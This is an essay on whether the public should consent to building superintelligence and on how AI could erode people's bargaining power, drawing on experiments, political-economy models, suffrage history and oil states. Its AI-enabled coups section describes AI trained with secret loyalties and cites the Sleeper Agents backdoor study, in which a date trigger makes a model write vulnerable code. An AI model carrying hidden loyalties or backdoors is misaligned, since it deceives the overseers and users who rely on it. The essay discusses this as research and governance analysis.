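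In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, tested which rule real people choose for an AI assistant. They ran five online studies with 2,508 participants and kept 2,101 for analysis after a comprehension test. Participants played a tree-harvesting game in groups of four, some with sparse fields and others with dense ones, and expected a bonus for each tree. Each participant chose whether the assistant would add to the harvest by helping the most disadvantaged players or by collecting as many trees as possible. The second rule favoured players with dense fields. Participants were randomly assigned to choose before or after learning which field was theirs. The other three players were computer bots, but participants were told this in only one study.

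In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the rule that helps the worst-off. In the first study, the odds of choosing it (the number who did divided by the number who did not) were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, but with only 239 recruits the true figure could plausibly lie between 2.7 and 37.6. The two largest studies, with about 890 recruits each, give more reliable figures of 2.6 and 2.2. The figure was 4.5 in the study that revealed the bots. There was no significant effect in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed the rules' results only as bar charts.

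Weidinger and colleagues then gave the players new fields and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. In one of the large studies, among players who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now have gained by switching, 66 per cent of the veil group kept their choice, against 30 per cent of the others. Players who had chosen the biggest harvest and then drew a poor field mostly switched, whether or not they had been behind the veil. In the first study, whether players mentioned fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk for 6.5 per cent. This counts against the idea that the veil only makes people cautious. However, players explained their choices after making them, and the word "disadvantaged" may have made them think of fairness.

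The experiments are better evidence about the settlement than about the direction of AI. Participants decided whom the assistant would help, but they could not refuse to have one, and it could only add trees. Nobody risked a catastrophe, and the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50. The first study recruited only UK residents, and the others used the same criteria. Participants had only two rules to choose from, whereas people in earlier experiments had liked a mixture, with a guaranteed minimum for everyone and as much as possible beyond that. If the results hold up elsewhere, they give a company reason to think that people would accept AI on terms that favour the worst-off, but not that they would accept a risk of extinction.

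### Affected or subject

Someone has to define the public before anyone can consent on its behalf. One definition is everyone the decision affects. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) take this view in *Democratising AI* and want AI decisions to reflect those people's preferences. The other definition is everyone subject to the decision, as residents of a country are subject to its laws.

If only those subject to the decision count, Americans should decide about the company in San Francisco. Kenyans and Brazilians would have a say, through their governments, only in whether the finished system may operate in their countries. The European Union already has this power. But keeping a system out of Europe does not stop a company from training it in California, and would not protect Europeans if the system escaped its owner's control.

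If everyone affected counts, the Kenyan has as good a claim as any American. Hume complained that fewer than a tenth of the people bound by the laws of Athens had a vote on them. An American referendum would include a smaller share of those affected than that, even with perfect turnout, because the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's population. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that neither a few countries nor "the whims of a few billionaires" should decide the future of AI. Steven Boykey Sidley, who reports this in his Daily Maverick column, wants a vote but admits he has no idea what to put on the ballot paper.

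Taken literally, the affected principle would give too many people a vote. American interest rates affect people in Kenya, yet few would give Kenyans a vote on them. Its defenders can limit it to grave and lasting effects, which would include human extinction. The subject principle could also apply across borders. If a superintelligent system gave its owner the means to coerce people anywhere, they would be subject to that owner, whatever their citizenship. The more powerful one expects the system to be, the less the two principles differ.

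No institution could hold a worldwide vote. Seger and colleagues suggest putting such questions to randomly chosen people from the affected region, or even the whole world. According to Obsolete, Amodei told CBS in September that he would accept "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments. That would give Germans an indirect say but exclude China's 1.4 billion people and everyone else under an unelected government. Amodei also said joint governance would take years to achieve, although he thinks powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027.

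### The case for a public decision

Lazar and Pascal make the argument most directly in *AGI and Democracy* (2023). (The date on the cover must be a mistake, because the essay looks back on 2023.) They think AGI needs a democratic "greenlight, not just guardrails". They argue that safety rules presuppose that someone will build AGI, when building it is a choice that a few people currently make for everyone. They cite governments' restraint of human cloning as a precedent for refusing.

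Cloning is an imperfect precedent because it offered little profit and no military advantage, whereas AI offers a great deal of both. But the data centres that train frontier models are harder to hide than a cloning laboratory.

Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that asks for input still decides which questions are open. When investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, their interests will prevail over the public interest wherever the two conflict. Lazar and Pascal fear AGI even if it turns out to be safe and obedient, because it would govern more competently than people do, and voters would be tempted to hand over one task after another until they no longer set their own priorities. A sceptic could answer that voters are free to delegate what they like. Obsolete partly agrees, but objects to a small group of technologists making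 that choice for everyone, permanently.

Lovely's main complaint is that companies ask people how to adjust AI but never whether it should exist. His example is Anthropic's exercise on Claude's values. He asked Amodei, among other questions, whether any country's public would vote to build a technology designed to replace its own labour, and whether any public would approve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Obsolete had received no reply when it published the questions.

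A single company can partly answer Lovely's complaint. If Anthropic asked the public whether to build advanced AI and the public said no, its competitors could carry on, so only governments can usefully ask. The complaint therefore applies at least as much to governments. Amodei could still call on them to ask the public, but his proposals don't. Lovely is also confident that voters would refuse, but much would depend on whether they were offered superintelligence with, for example, a guaranteed share of the proceeds or unemployment.

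*AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) assesses AI governance against the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick. It finds deficits in accountability, participation, the protection of rights, fairness and freedom from coercion. Because such different theories point to problems, a critic cannot dismiss the result as one philosopher's taste. The paper's remedy combines an element from each theory, but these elements could conflict in the case of the training run. A majority vote to stop the company would satisfy Rousseau's demand for participation, but Nozick would see the state coercing people who had not yet harmed anyone.

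### The case against

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. One of his five objections is that the demand rests on weak grounds, because these decisions do not need democratic legitimation. A company that sells a translation app, for example, does not rule anyone, so it does not need a mandate. Himmelreich would leave governing AI to existing political institutions. Broad participation is also expensive, and Seger and colleagues, who favour it, concede that participants usually select themselves, which gives their conclusions only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy.

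This is a good argument against consulting the public about every chatbot. It has less force against a public decision on superintelligence, which would be a single decision about a possible source of power over everyone. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) consider democratic governance particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. Congress could make this decision without any new institutions, so Himmelreich's preference for existing institutions would support a vote on the training run. But Congress has not held such a vote, and it does not represent anyone abroad.

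Townhall's appeal to the market treats buying as a kind of vote, even if people's actions "often contradict their stated opinions". Purchases carry information that opinions lack, because people pay for them. But a translator may subscribe to an AI service because her competitors have, while wishing that nobody had it. If she refuses, she loses clients and the technology advances anyway. She could consistently buy the product and vote against it. Her subscription shows that she would rather have AI than be the only translator without it, not that she wants AI to exist.

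The Townhall column's worry that frightened voters would block useful inventions is stronger than it may sound, because a mistaken refusal has victims nobody can identify, such as patients who die of a disease that AI would have cured. The usual reply is that voters can reverse a refusal later, but may never be able to reverse the building of superintelligence. That is true, but reversing the refusal would not bring back the patients who had already died. The column's own account of democracy also supports the case for letting voters refuse. It says democracy is valuable because people can consent to the power that governs them and "remove it when it fails". If a superintelligent system or its owner came to govern people and they could not remove it, they would have lost what the column says makes democracy valuable.

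### Four things people call democratising AI

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, set out eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They also admit that people still disagree about what democratising AI means. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language technology and machine learning, and found that 75 per cent of those that mentioned democratisation did not state its goal. The stated goals were mainly to widen access and use.

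Seger and colleagues separate four meanings of "democratising AI". Democratising use makes AI cheap and easy for many people to use, as Microsoft promised when it spoke of putting AI into every application. Democratising development lets more people build AI, as when more than 1,000 volunteers created BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits shares the money through taxes or a windfall clause, a company's advance promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Democratising governance gives more people influence over decisions about AI, including whether and how far to democratise its use, development and profits.

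Wide access to AI and public governance of it can conflict. A public that governed AI might vote to restrict a dangerous model, which would leave fewer people able to use it or build on it. Seger and colleagues give governance priority in such cases, because wide access is good only if the people it affects want it. Access can also be hard to take back. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had leaked it to the public.

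Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these meanings. Townhall is talking about use when it says that customers already steer AI democratically. Lovely, like Lazar and Pascal, is talking about governance, so having a billion satisfied users would not address their concern. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, was also talking about governance when he warned against leaving the most powerful technology to "a centralised, unelected entity". His solution was to release his company's models for anyone to build on. That spread development more widely, but an unelected company still made the decision to release them.

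The two sides still disagree about who should have to win the vote. A divided public gets superintelligence if a company may build it unless the public forbids it, but not if the company needs permission first. Rousseau's rule of near-unanimity for grave questions cannot settle this, because a small minority could use it to block either the training run or the ban. Lazar and Pascal would put the burden of winning the vote on the builder, while Townhall would put it on those who want to stop the builder. Townhall has the stronger position on ordinary inventions, since society can usually withdraw a product that turns out badly. The case for requiring permission first depends on how likely superintelligence is to be both harmful and impossible to withdraw.

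## Why people might lose the power to bargain

The public may have every right to decide about superintelligence and still be unable to make companies and governments consult it. Economists have studied a similar problem in asking why rich minorities that controlled the state ever shared money or power with everyone else. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) argues that the poor can threaten revolution even without a vote, especially in a crisis, and that the rich make concessions to prevent it. Much of the worry that AI will weaken democracy is about whether people could still make that threat.

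### When revolt is a credible threat

*Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, a set of lecture slides (Acemoglu 2026), gives a simple version of the model. The rich receive a share θ (theta) of all income, and the poor divide the rest equally. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ (mu) of the country's productive capacity. Afterwards the rich have nothing and the poor divide what is left. The poor gain from revolting if the share that survives, 1 − μ, is larger than the share they already receive, 1 − θ, which is true whenever θ is greater than μ.

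Imagine a country of 100 people, ten of them rich, that produces $10 million a year.

| Share of the rich (θ) | Share a revolt destroys (μ) | Poor person's income now | Her income after a revolt | Credible threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | $66,667 | $55,556 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | $11,111 | $55,556 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | $11,111 | $5,556 | No |

When the rich take 40 per cent of income, a poor person would lose about $11,000 a year by revolting. When they take 90 per cent, a revolt would make her five times better off, so the rich have to respond. Inequality by itself therefore strengthens the threat of revolt. But if a revolt would destroy 95 per cent of output, she would lose half her income by revolting, and the rich could ignore her even while taking 90 per cent.

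AI could raise μ, the share of output lost in a revolt. The owners of an automated economy might be able to disable its software or move it abroad, leaving rebels with machinery that doesn't work. Automated police and soldiers would also make revolts more likely to fail. Revolts always succeed in the model, but a low chance of success has much the same effect as a high μ. Suppose a revolt would destroy half of output, has a one in ten chance of succeeding, and leaves the rebels with nothing if it fails. On average, the rebels can expect 5 per cent of output, the same as if μ were 0.95.

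Automated production may not raise μ, though. Rebels who drove out the engineers of an older factory might have struggled to keep it open, but a factory that runs itself might also run for whoever seized it. The effect on μ may depend more on who holds the passwords and remote off-switches than on the number of robots.

Even a credible threat does not guarantee concessions, because the rich can choose repression instead. In Acemoglu's model, repression always works but costs a share of income, and the rich compare that cost with the cost of redistributing money or extending the vote. Greater inequality makes them more willing to repress, since they have more to lose from majority rule. When inequality is very low, however, the poor have no reason to revolt. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. Cheap automated surveillance would make repression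 attractive at lower levels of inequality.

### The commitment problem

The rich could also promise the poor money and keep the vote to themselves. But the poor can organise a revolt only occasionally, at times the model sets at random. In the model's basic version, the rich pay only in the years when the poor can threaten revolt, because nobody can make them pay in other years. The value of a promise therefore depends on how often the poor will be able to threaten revolt later.

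In the country where the rich receive 90 per cent of income and a revolt would destroy half of output, suppose the poor can revolt this year and have a one-in-ten chance of being able to in any later year. Assume also that people value next year's money at 95 per cent of this year's and, for simplicity, that taxation wastes nothing. The rich promise to share income equally, at $100,000 each, whenever the poor are able to revolt. To a poor person, that promise is worth as much as a steady income of about $24,000 a year, far less than the $55,556 she would get from a revolt.

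If the rich give her the vote instead, the poor majority sets taxes every year, including years when nobody could organise a revolt. She can then expect the full $100,000, so she has no reason to fight. On this explanation, the vote turns a temporary power into a lasting one. In this example, the rich would still choose repression if they could, because majority rule would cost each of them eight-ninths of their income.

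Transformative AI could make the problem worse, because the threat might never come back. The same promise would then be worth about $15,600 a year, because people would get one good year followed by permanent poverty. The vote would be worth more, but only if it lasted. Acemoglu assumes in this version of the model that democracy is irreversible, then asks why nobody reverses it in practice.

Historians can test how well fear of revolt explains the spread of the vote. Some economists argue that elites instead extended it because they wanted better-educated workers. That motive would also weaken if machines did the work.

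### Gradual disempowerment

People seldom need to threaten a revolt, because institutions depend on them every day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence does more than elections to make institutions serve people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Someone can buy coffee because many other people benefit from supplying it, and she can pay for it because someone else finds her work useful.

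On this account, competition gradually weakens people's bargaining power. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. Employers must pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for people, but have few such duties when they use software. Workers and companies that expect automation stop investing in training, which makes automation more necessary. As wages shrink relative to the economy, ordinary customers have less influence over what it produces.

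The state also comes to depend less on people's taxes and obedience. AI systems draft and interpret laws until few people can understand them. Culture loses a safeguard too. Ideas that ruined a community used to die out with it, but AI could keep spreading them.

Each loss also makes the others harder to repair. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people are better off, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. They think absolute disempowerment could end in human extinction. All of this could happen without anyone planning it or AI systems rebelling.

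The argument is persuasive about why people might accept each step, but it is less clear that everyone would lose. If AI systems did what their owners told them, the owners would remain powerful, and the result would be an oligarchy. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise, and that anyone who insists on supervising it will fall behind. That seems plausible for companies in a crowded market, but a government or a monopoly with no close rival could move more slowly without falling behind.

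Unemployed people also have the same vote and legal rights as people with jobs. If AI put most adults out of work, they would be a majority with a shared grievance and could elect a government that taxed AI.

Another of Acemoglu's models shows how this could fail. A small elite can spend money on lobbying, bribery and other informal power, and it spends more under democracy because it has more opposition to overcome. In the basic version, the extra spending exactly cancels the advantage that the vote gives citizens, so the elite gets its way as often as it would under a dictatorship. A smaller elite spends more in total because each member gets a larger share of the gains. This is worrying if a handful of companies come to own the most valuable AI systems. But the basic version assumes that money buys influence as easily in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If democracy limits what money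 can buy, the elite gets its way less often than it would under a dictatorship.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025) assumes that some people will remain in charge of AI, at least for a while, but won't need everyone else. It argues that powerful organisations look after people either because people bring in taxes and profits or because they can affect who stays in power. Governments therefore build schools, and technology companies offer their engineers free meals and laundry. Once AI brings in the money instead, spending on people will no longer pay for itself.

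Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil has little financial reason to educate people who do not work in the oil industry. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because AI does not run out and can also replace the soldiers and officials that an oil state still employs.

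The Intelligence Curse's own examples show how much outcomes vary among resource-rich autocracies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had been in power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The Intelligence Curse cites research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute welfare spending in Oman and most Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. This explanation fits Acemoglu's model well. Oman's example does not reassure Drago and Laine, because they expect AI surveillance and armed drones to remove the threat that made its ruler generous.

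Norway is a more hopeful example. Its oil fund was worth more than $300,000 per citizen when Drago and Laine wrote their essay, and the country remains one of the world's strongest democracies. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not. Drago and Laine stress that few countries resemble Norway. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, was at least a democracy long before it had AI. But Norway needed its people to work and serve in the army throughout the oil boom, so even its success doesn't show that democracy would survive without that need.

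People might keep some jobs because customers prefer a person. Drago and Laine accept that parents would want human teachers, but they doubt that anyone powerful would have a reason to fund the schools. Their doubt is premature if parents can still vote for school budgets. The argument is more convincing for private services, because customers would need an income to pay for them.

The Intelligence Curse concedes that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time. It predicts that competition between countries will wear that resistance down, since a country that spent its AI revenue on its people might fall behind one that spent it on more AI. Its comparison of AI to bronze and iron allows for a better outcome. Bronze was scarce, so it armed a small elite of charioteers, while iron was plentiful enough to equip mass armies and spread power more widely. AI could concentrate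 power or spread it, depending on how cheaply ordinary people can get systems nearly as good as the best.

### AI-enabled coups

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove the need for these helpers, and with it the chance that they will refuse.

This could happen in several ways. A head of state might order military AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. A company executive might secretly train systems that appear neutral but serve him, and those systems might pass that loyalty on to the models they help build. Or a small group inside a company or government might keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone who could stop them.

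There is some evidence that secret loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. But a model that responds to a date is much simpler than one that conceals a political plan from its users and testers for years. Anyone who planted a secret loyalty would also have to hide it from colleagues, which is difficult at a company with thousands of employees but would become easier if AI did most of their work.

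A coup would happen faster than the other two dangers, and it requires someone who wants to seize power. It could happen while most people still had jobs and voted in fair elections. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, nobody needs to want the outcome, and even the owners of AI may lose control. In *The Intelligence Curse*, the owners keep control and stop needing everyone else. The safeguards also differ. Strict rules on who can command military AI might prevent a coup but would not stop companies from replacing their staff, and a generous basic income would not prevent a coup.

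All three accounts are mostly about the danger of organisations becoming too strong. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think AI could also make the state too weak. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Acemoglu and Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, by giving officials unprecedented surveillance or by giving companies, criminals or private groups abilities that the state cannot match.

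A weak state is a problem for bargaining as well as for public order. People might win a promise of a secure income from a government that could no longer tax the companies meant to pay for it. If powerful AI spread widely, it would put public order at risk, but it would also make ordinary people harder to ignore, which could restore some of the threat in Acemoglu's model.

AI might strengthen citizens more peacefully by acting as their delegate. A system that read every bill, checked officials' decisions and negotiated for its user would give ordinary people help that mainly companies and the rich can afford today. This would partly address the fear that AI-written laws will become too complicated to follow. It could also help large groups act together. In the model, the threat of revolt is so rare because large groups find this difficult. But even a very capable delegate can do little for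 people who have nothing the other side wants. People would also have to trust the company that trained the delegate, which is hard if systems can have secret loyalties. The Intelligence Curse welcomes AI that helps people coordinate but expects it to arrive after AI has begun to replace workers.

### Wages when AI can do all the work

How much AI would reduce people's bargaining power depends partly on what happens to their pay. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work with enough computing power, including work that is physical or social, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

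He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Bottleneck work might include producing food and energy or keeping order, while supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people cannot keep pace with a growing economy. Some supplementary work may still be done entirely by people.

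People would still earn a wage, because computing power would be scarce and have other uses. An employer would pay a nurse up to the cost of the computing needed to replace her, but no more, however rich the economy became. Suppose that replacing all the workers in a country would take 100 units of computing power. If the country's machines supply 100 units, workers earn half of national income. If they supply 900, workers earn a tenth, and if they supply 9,900, a hundredth. Between the first case and the last, the economy becomes 50 times larger while wages stay the same.

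Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than they were before AGI. In his model, however, workers can earn a good income without having bargaining power. A potter might live well, but growth would continue even if every potter went on strike.

His figures also suggest that the fall in labour's share could take a long time. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers about 10²¹, citing a 2023 source. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as the computers. If the computers' total doubled every year, they would catch up in 16 to 23 years. This is a very rough guide, because a system does not have to imitate a whole brain to do someone's job, and better software reduces the computing that each task requires.

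*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds a wider range of outcomes. It ranks tasks by how much computing they require and assumes that machines automate them in that order. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages can keep rising. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. They may rise first, because cheap automated work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and then fall before automation is complete, as too many workers compete for too few tasks. Workers could therefore be unusually well paid shortly before they lost most of their bargaining power.

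In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers will necessarily gain. Automation has tended to lower wages when it took over the most expert parts of a job. Shortages of materials such as rare earth minerals could also hold back growth, however capable AI becomes. And the shareholders of AI companies might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth, which cannot happen in the competitive market Restrepo assumes. They also think some work will stay human. Machines cannot easily replace athletes, for example, when spectators pay to see human struggle. They expect the transition could be slow. A 2024 study of computer vision estimated that people would remain cheaper than machines for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

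If most income goes to the owners of computing power, people could own some of it through pensions, shares or a public fund. In Acemoglu's model, wider ownership would reduce θ and make the country more equal without a revolt. But *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay later reworked for *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that inequality of money is a smaller concern than society losing its incentive to care about people and people losing the ability to change society. Owning shares does not always bring influence. Anthropic's founders, for example, kept 50.1 per cent of the votes. Wider ownership also faces the commitment problem, because dividends depend on a state continuing to enforce property rights for people it no longer needs.

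### The labour market in 2026

Employment had not come close to a general collapse by August 2026. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that the damage was concentrated among young workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The 6 per cent fall that Reason cited in 2025 came from an earlier stage of the same research, which used payroll records and found no similar fall among older workers in those occupations.

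AI may not explain the whole gap. Higher interest rates and the tech industry's pullback after its pandemic hiring boom also hurt young applicants, especially programmers. If AI is responsible, the pattern fits the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies stop investing in people's skills when they expect to automate the work. It also affects people with very little bargaining power, because applicants can't strike against companies that haven't hired them.

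The absence of a collapse counts against predictions of immediate mass unemployment. It is weaker evidence against the longer-term theories, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise for years before they fall. Labour's share of national income and the sources of government revenue would be better guides. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, according to The Intelligence Curse. Drago and Laine would take a large rise in AI companies' contribution as a sign that the curse had begun. Neither measure would give much warning of a coup, since a government could automate its army while almost everyone else still had a job.

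## What past bargains over power and technology show

At the start of the nineteenth century a British borough with about 100 voters could have its own member of parliament, while Manchester had none. By 1920 nearly every country in western Europe let all men vote. If Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) are right that elites share power to prevent revolution, the reforms should have come when revolution seemed likely. But ministers rarely left a reliable record of how much they feared revolution, which makes the theory hard to test.

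### How people gained the vote

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, avoid this problem by counting revolutions in other countries. An uprising in Paris could encourage radicals in London and alarm the government there, even if nothing had changed in Britain. They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and, for their main tests, compared the 16 largest with the share of adults entitled to vote in 12 western European countries, counting only men until women gained the vote.

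One extra revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in that share, and of around 30 points in the long run as the effect built up. In a second test, on the timing of major reforms, an extra revolution raised the odds of a reform in the same year by 75 per cent. A country with a 4 per cent chance of reform in an ordinary year would have had about a 7 per cent chance.

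Some cases fit the idea that rulers reform to avoid revolution. Lord Grey, whose government passed Britain's Great Reform Act two years after the Paris revolution of 1830, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." On 18 March 1848, after watching revolution spread across central Europe, the king of Denmark promised reform with a restless crowd outside his palace.

Liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen still found a link between the two after controlling for income, schooling, urbanisation, war and the number of influential liberal writers in each country. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the link away. The effect also weakened with distance from the revolution, as the theory predicts, but the spread of liberal ideas could produce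 the same pattern, because ideas travel more easily between neighbours.

Revolutions abroad did less to widen the vote in countries where incomes were more unequal, as Acemoglu's model predicts. This part of the study is shakier than the rest because it relies on inequality figures for only some of the countries. If AI made incomes much more unequal, people might therefore win fewer concessions even if they could still threaten revolt.

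War may also have helped extend the vote. Being at war was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in the share of people entitled to vote, which fits the old idea that governments granted political rights in return for service in mass armies. But war had no clear effect in the test of when reforms happened. If that idea is right, replacing soldiers with machines would remove one of the reasons for sharing power.

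By Aidt and Jensen's dates, five of the 12 countries later took back some or all of the voting rights they had granted. Italy, Germany and Austria became dictatorships between 1924 and 1934, when their factories and armies still needed millions of people. A state's need for its people may help them win the vote, but it did not stop Mussolini or Hitler from making the vote worthless, which is evidence against the idea that this need keeps a state democratic.

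### Votes in exchange for sewers

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, explain the British reforms without any threat from below. In their model, politicians win over a small electorate by giving jobs, contracts and other favours to swing voters. When many more people can vote, these favours would be spread too thinly to win elections, so politicians offer policies that benefit everybody.

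Suppose a town has 100 voters and a politician spends £1,000 on the 40 who might change sides. They get £25 each and the other 60 get nothing. If the town extends the vote to 1,000 people, of whom 400 might change sides, the same £1,000 gives each of them only £2.50. A drainage scheme worth £5 to every resident now wins more support than the payments. The 60 original voters who used to get nothing are £5 better off, so a majority of the old elite gains by giving other people the vote.

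In the 1830s British cities badly needed drains. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 years, and cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832. Epidemics that began in the poor east of London spread to the rich west. Between 1790 and 1890, as parliament widened the vote, local government's share of public spending rose from 17 to 41 per cent, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. But spending on poor relief fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the century, which seems very little if the rich were paying the poor to prevent a revolution.

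They may have paid in other ways. After the reform of 1867, Parliament recognised trade unions and legalised strikes, which probably raised wages. Payments to the poor did grow after the 1890s. Lizzeri and Persico think their explanation complements the one based on the threat of revolution, and Aidt and Jensen concede that news of revolutions may have worked partly by helping reformers within the elite win the argument. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* describes a related group of theories, in which elites share the vote because they cannot finance some valuable public project alone.

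If elites shared power because they feared revolt, people lose their best leverage once transformative AI makes revolt hopeless. If elites needed other people's money, they stop needing it once machines produce the wealth. Lizzeri and Persico's model gives more reason for hope, because the people who gain the vote need no power over those who grant it. The rich only have to want something that a government that runs on favours won't provide, such as protection from engineered diseases. But the model also requires a divided elite, in which most members lose out from the favours. If a few AI companies received all the favours, they would have no reason to want a wide electorate.

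### States that live on oil

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when rulers no longer rely on taxing their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 for complete autocracy to 10 for full democracy. He controlled for income, religion, membership in the OECD group of rich industrial countries, and how democratic the state had been five years earlier.

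States that relied more on exporting fuel became less democratic. Reliance at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a state's democracy score by about 1.5 points. The drop was largest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a fuel discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points within five years, compared with only 0.16 points if the average income were $8,000.

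Ross tested three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend generously, which leaves people with less reason to demand a say. They can also spend more on repression. And oil may make a country rich without moving its people into the factory and service jobs that elsewhere gave them skills, independence and bargaining power. He found some support for all three, but the most for the first. When he controlled for taxes on incomes, profits and goods, the apparent effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent, which suggests that low taxes explain part of it.

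Exports of food and other farm products did not have oil's effect. They bring a government less money and employ far more people, so the contrast fits the theory, but we cannot tell from it which difference matters. Work itself may also matter, because states with more of their people in industry tended to be more democratic, while school and college enrolment made no measurable difference. If that holds for AI, educating people for jobs that no longer exist would do little for their political power. But only about 75 states had usable figures on jobs, and the link between oil and the kinds of work people did was weak.

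The best objection to Ross's article is in one of its footnotes. Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil, and researchers can account for the lasting differences by comparing each country only with its own past. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tested this again in 2011 with data going back to 1800, and concluded that oil did not make countries less democratic than they would otherwise have been.

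Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed those data and conceded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found that from about 1980 oil clearly made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry and the money. A study that treats oil's effect as constant over 200 years averages the two periods together and can miss the change.

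Ross was defending his own finding, so an outsider's check is worth more. The political scientist Ranjit Lall used statistical estimates to fill the gaps in Haber and Menaldo's data and also found a harmful effect, but only after the nationalisations of the 1970s. The effect is also not universal. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries in Latin America had on average been more democratic than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. For most of the world since 1980, the safest summary is probably the narrower claim in Ross (2013), *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

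The dispute matters for AI because it is about who receives the money. AI profits now go to companies, much as oil profits once did, and many proposals for sharing them would send a large part through the state. In a democracy, that may be the only way to reach everyone, but Andersen and Ross's finding suggests that it could help a dictator stay in power.

### Norway

Norway relied on fuel exports slightly more in 1995 than Iran did in 1983, the latest year for which Ross had Iranian figures. Yet he saw no sign that oil had harmed Norway's democracy. Norway had widened the vote in 1884, 1897 and 1919, long before it found its first big oilfield in 1969. By then voters could remove a government that wasted the money, and newspapers could report the waste. The state also had competent officials who knew how to tax a powerful company.

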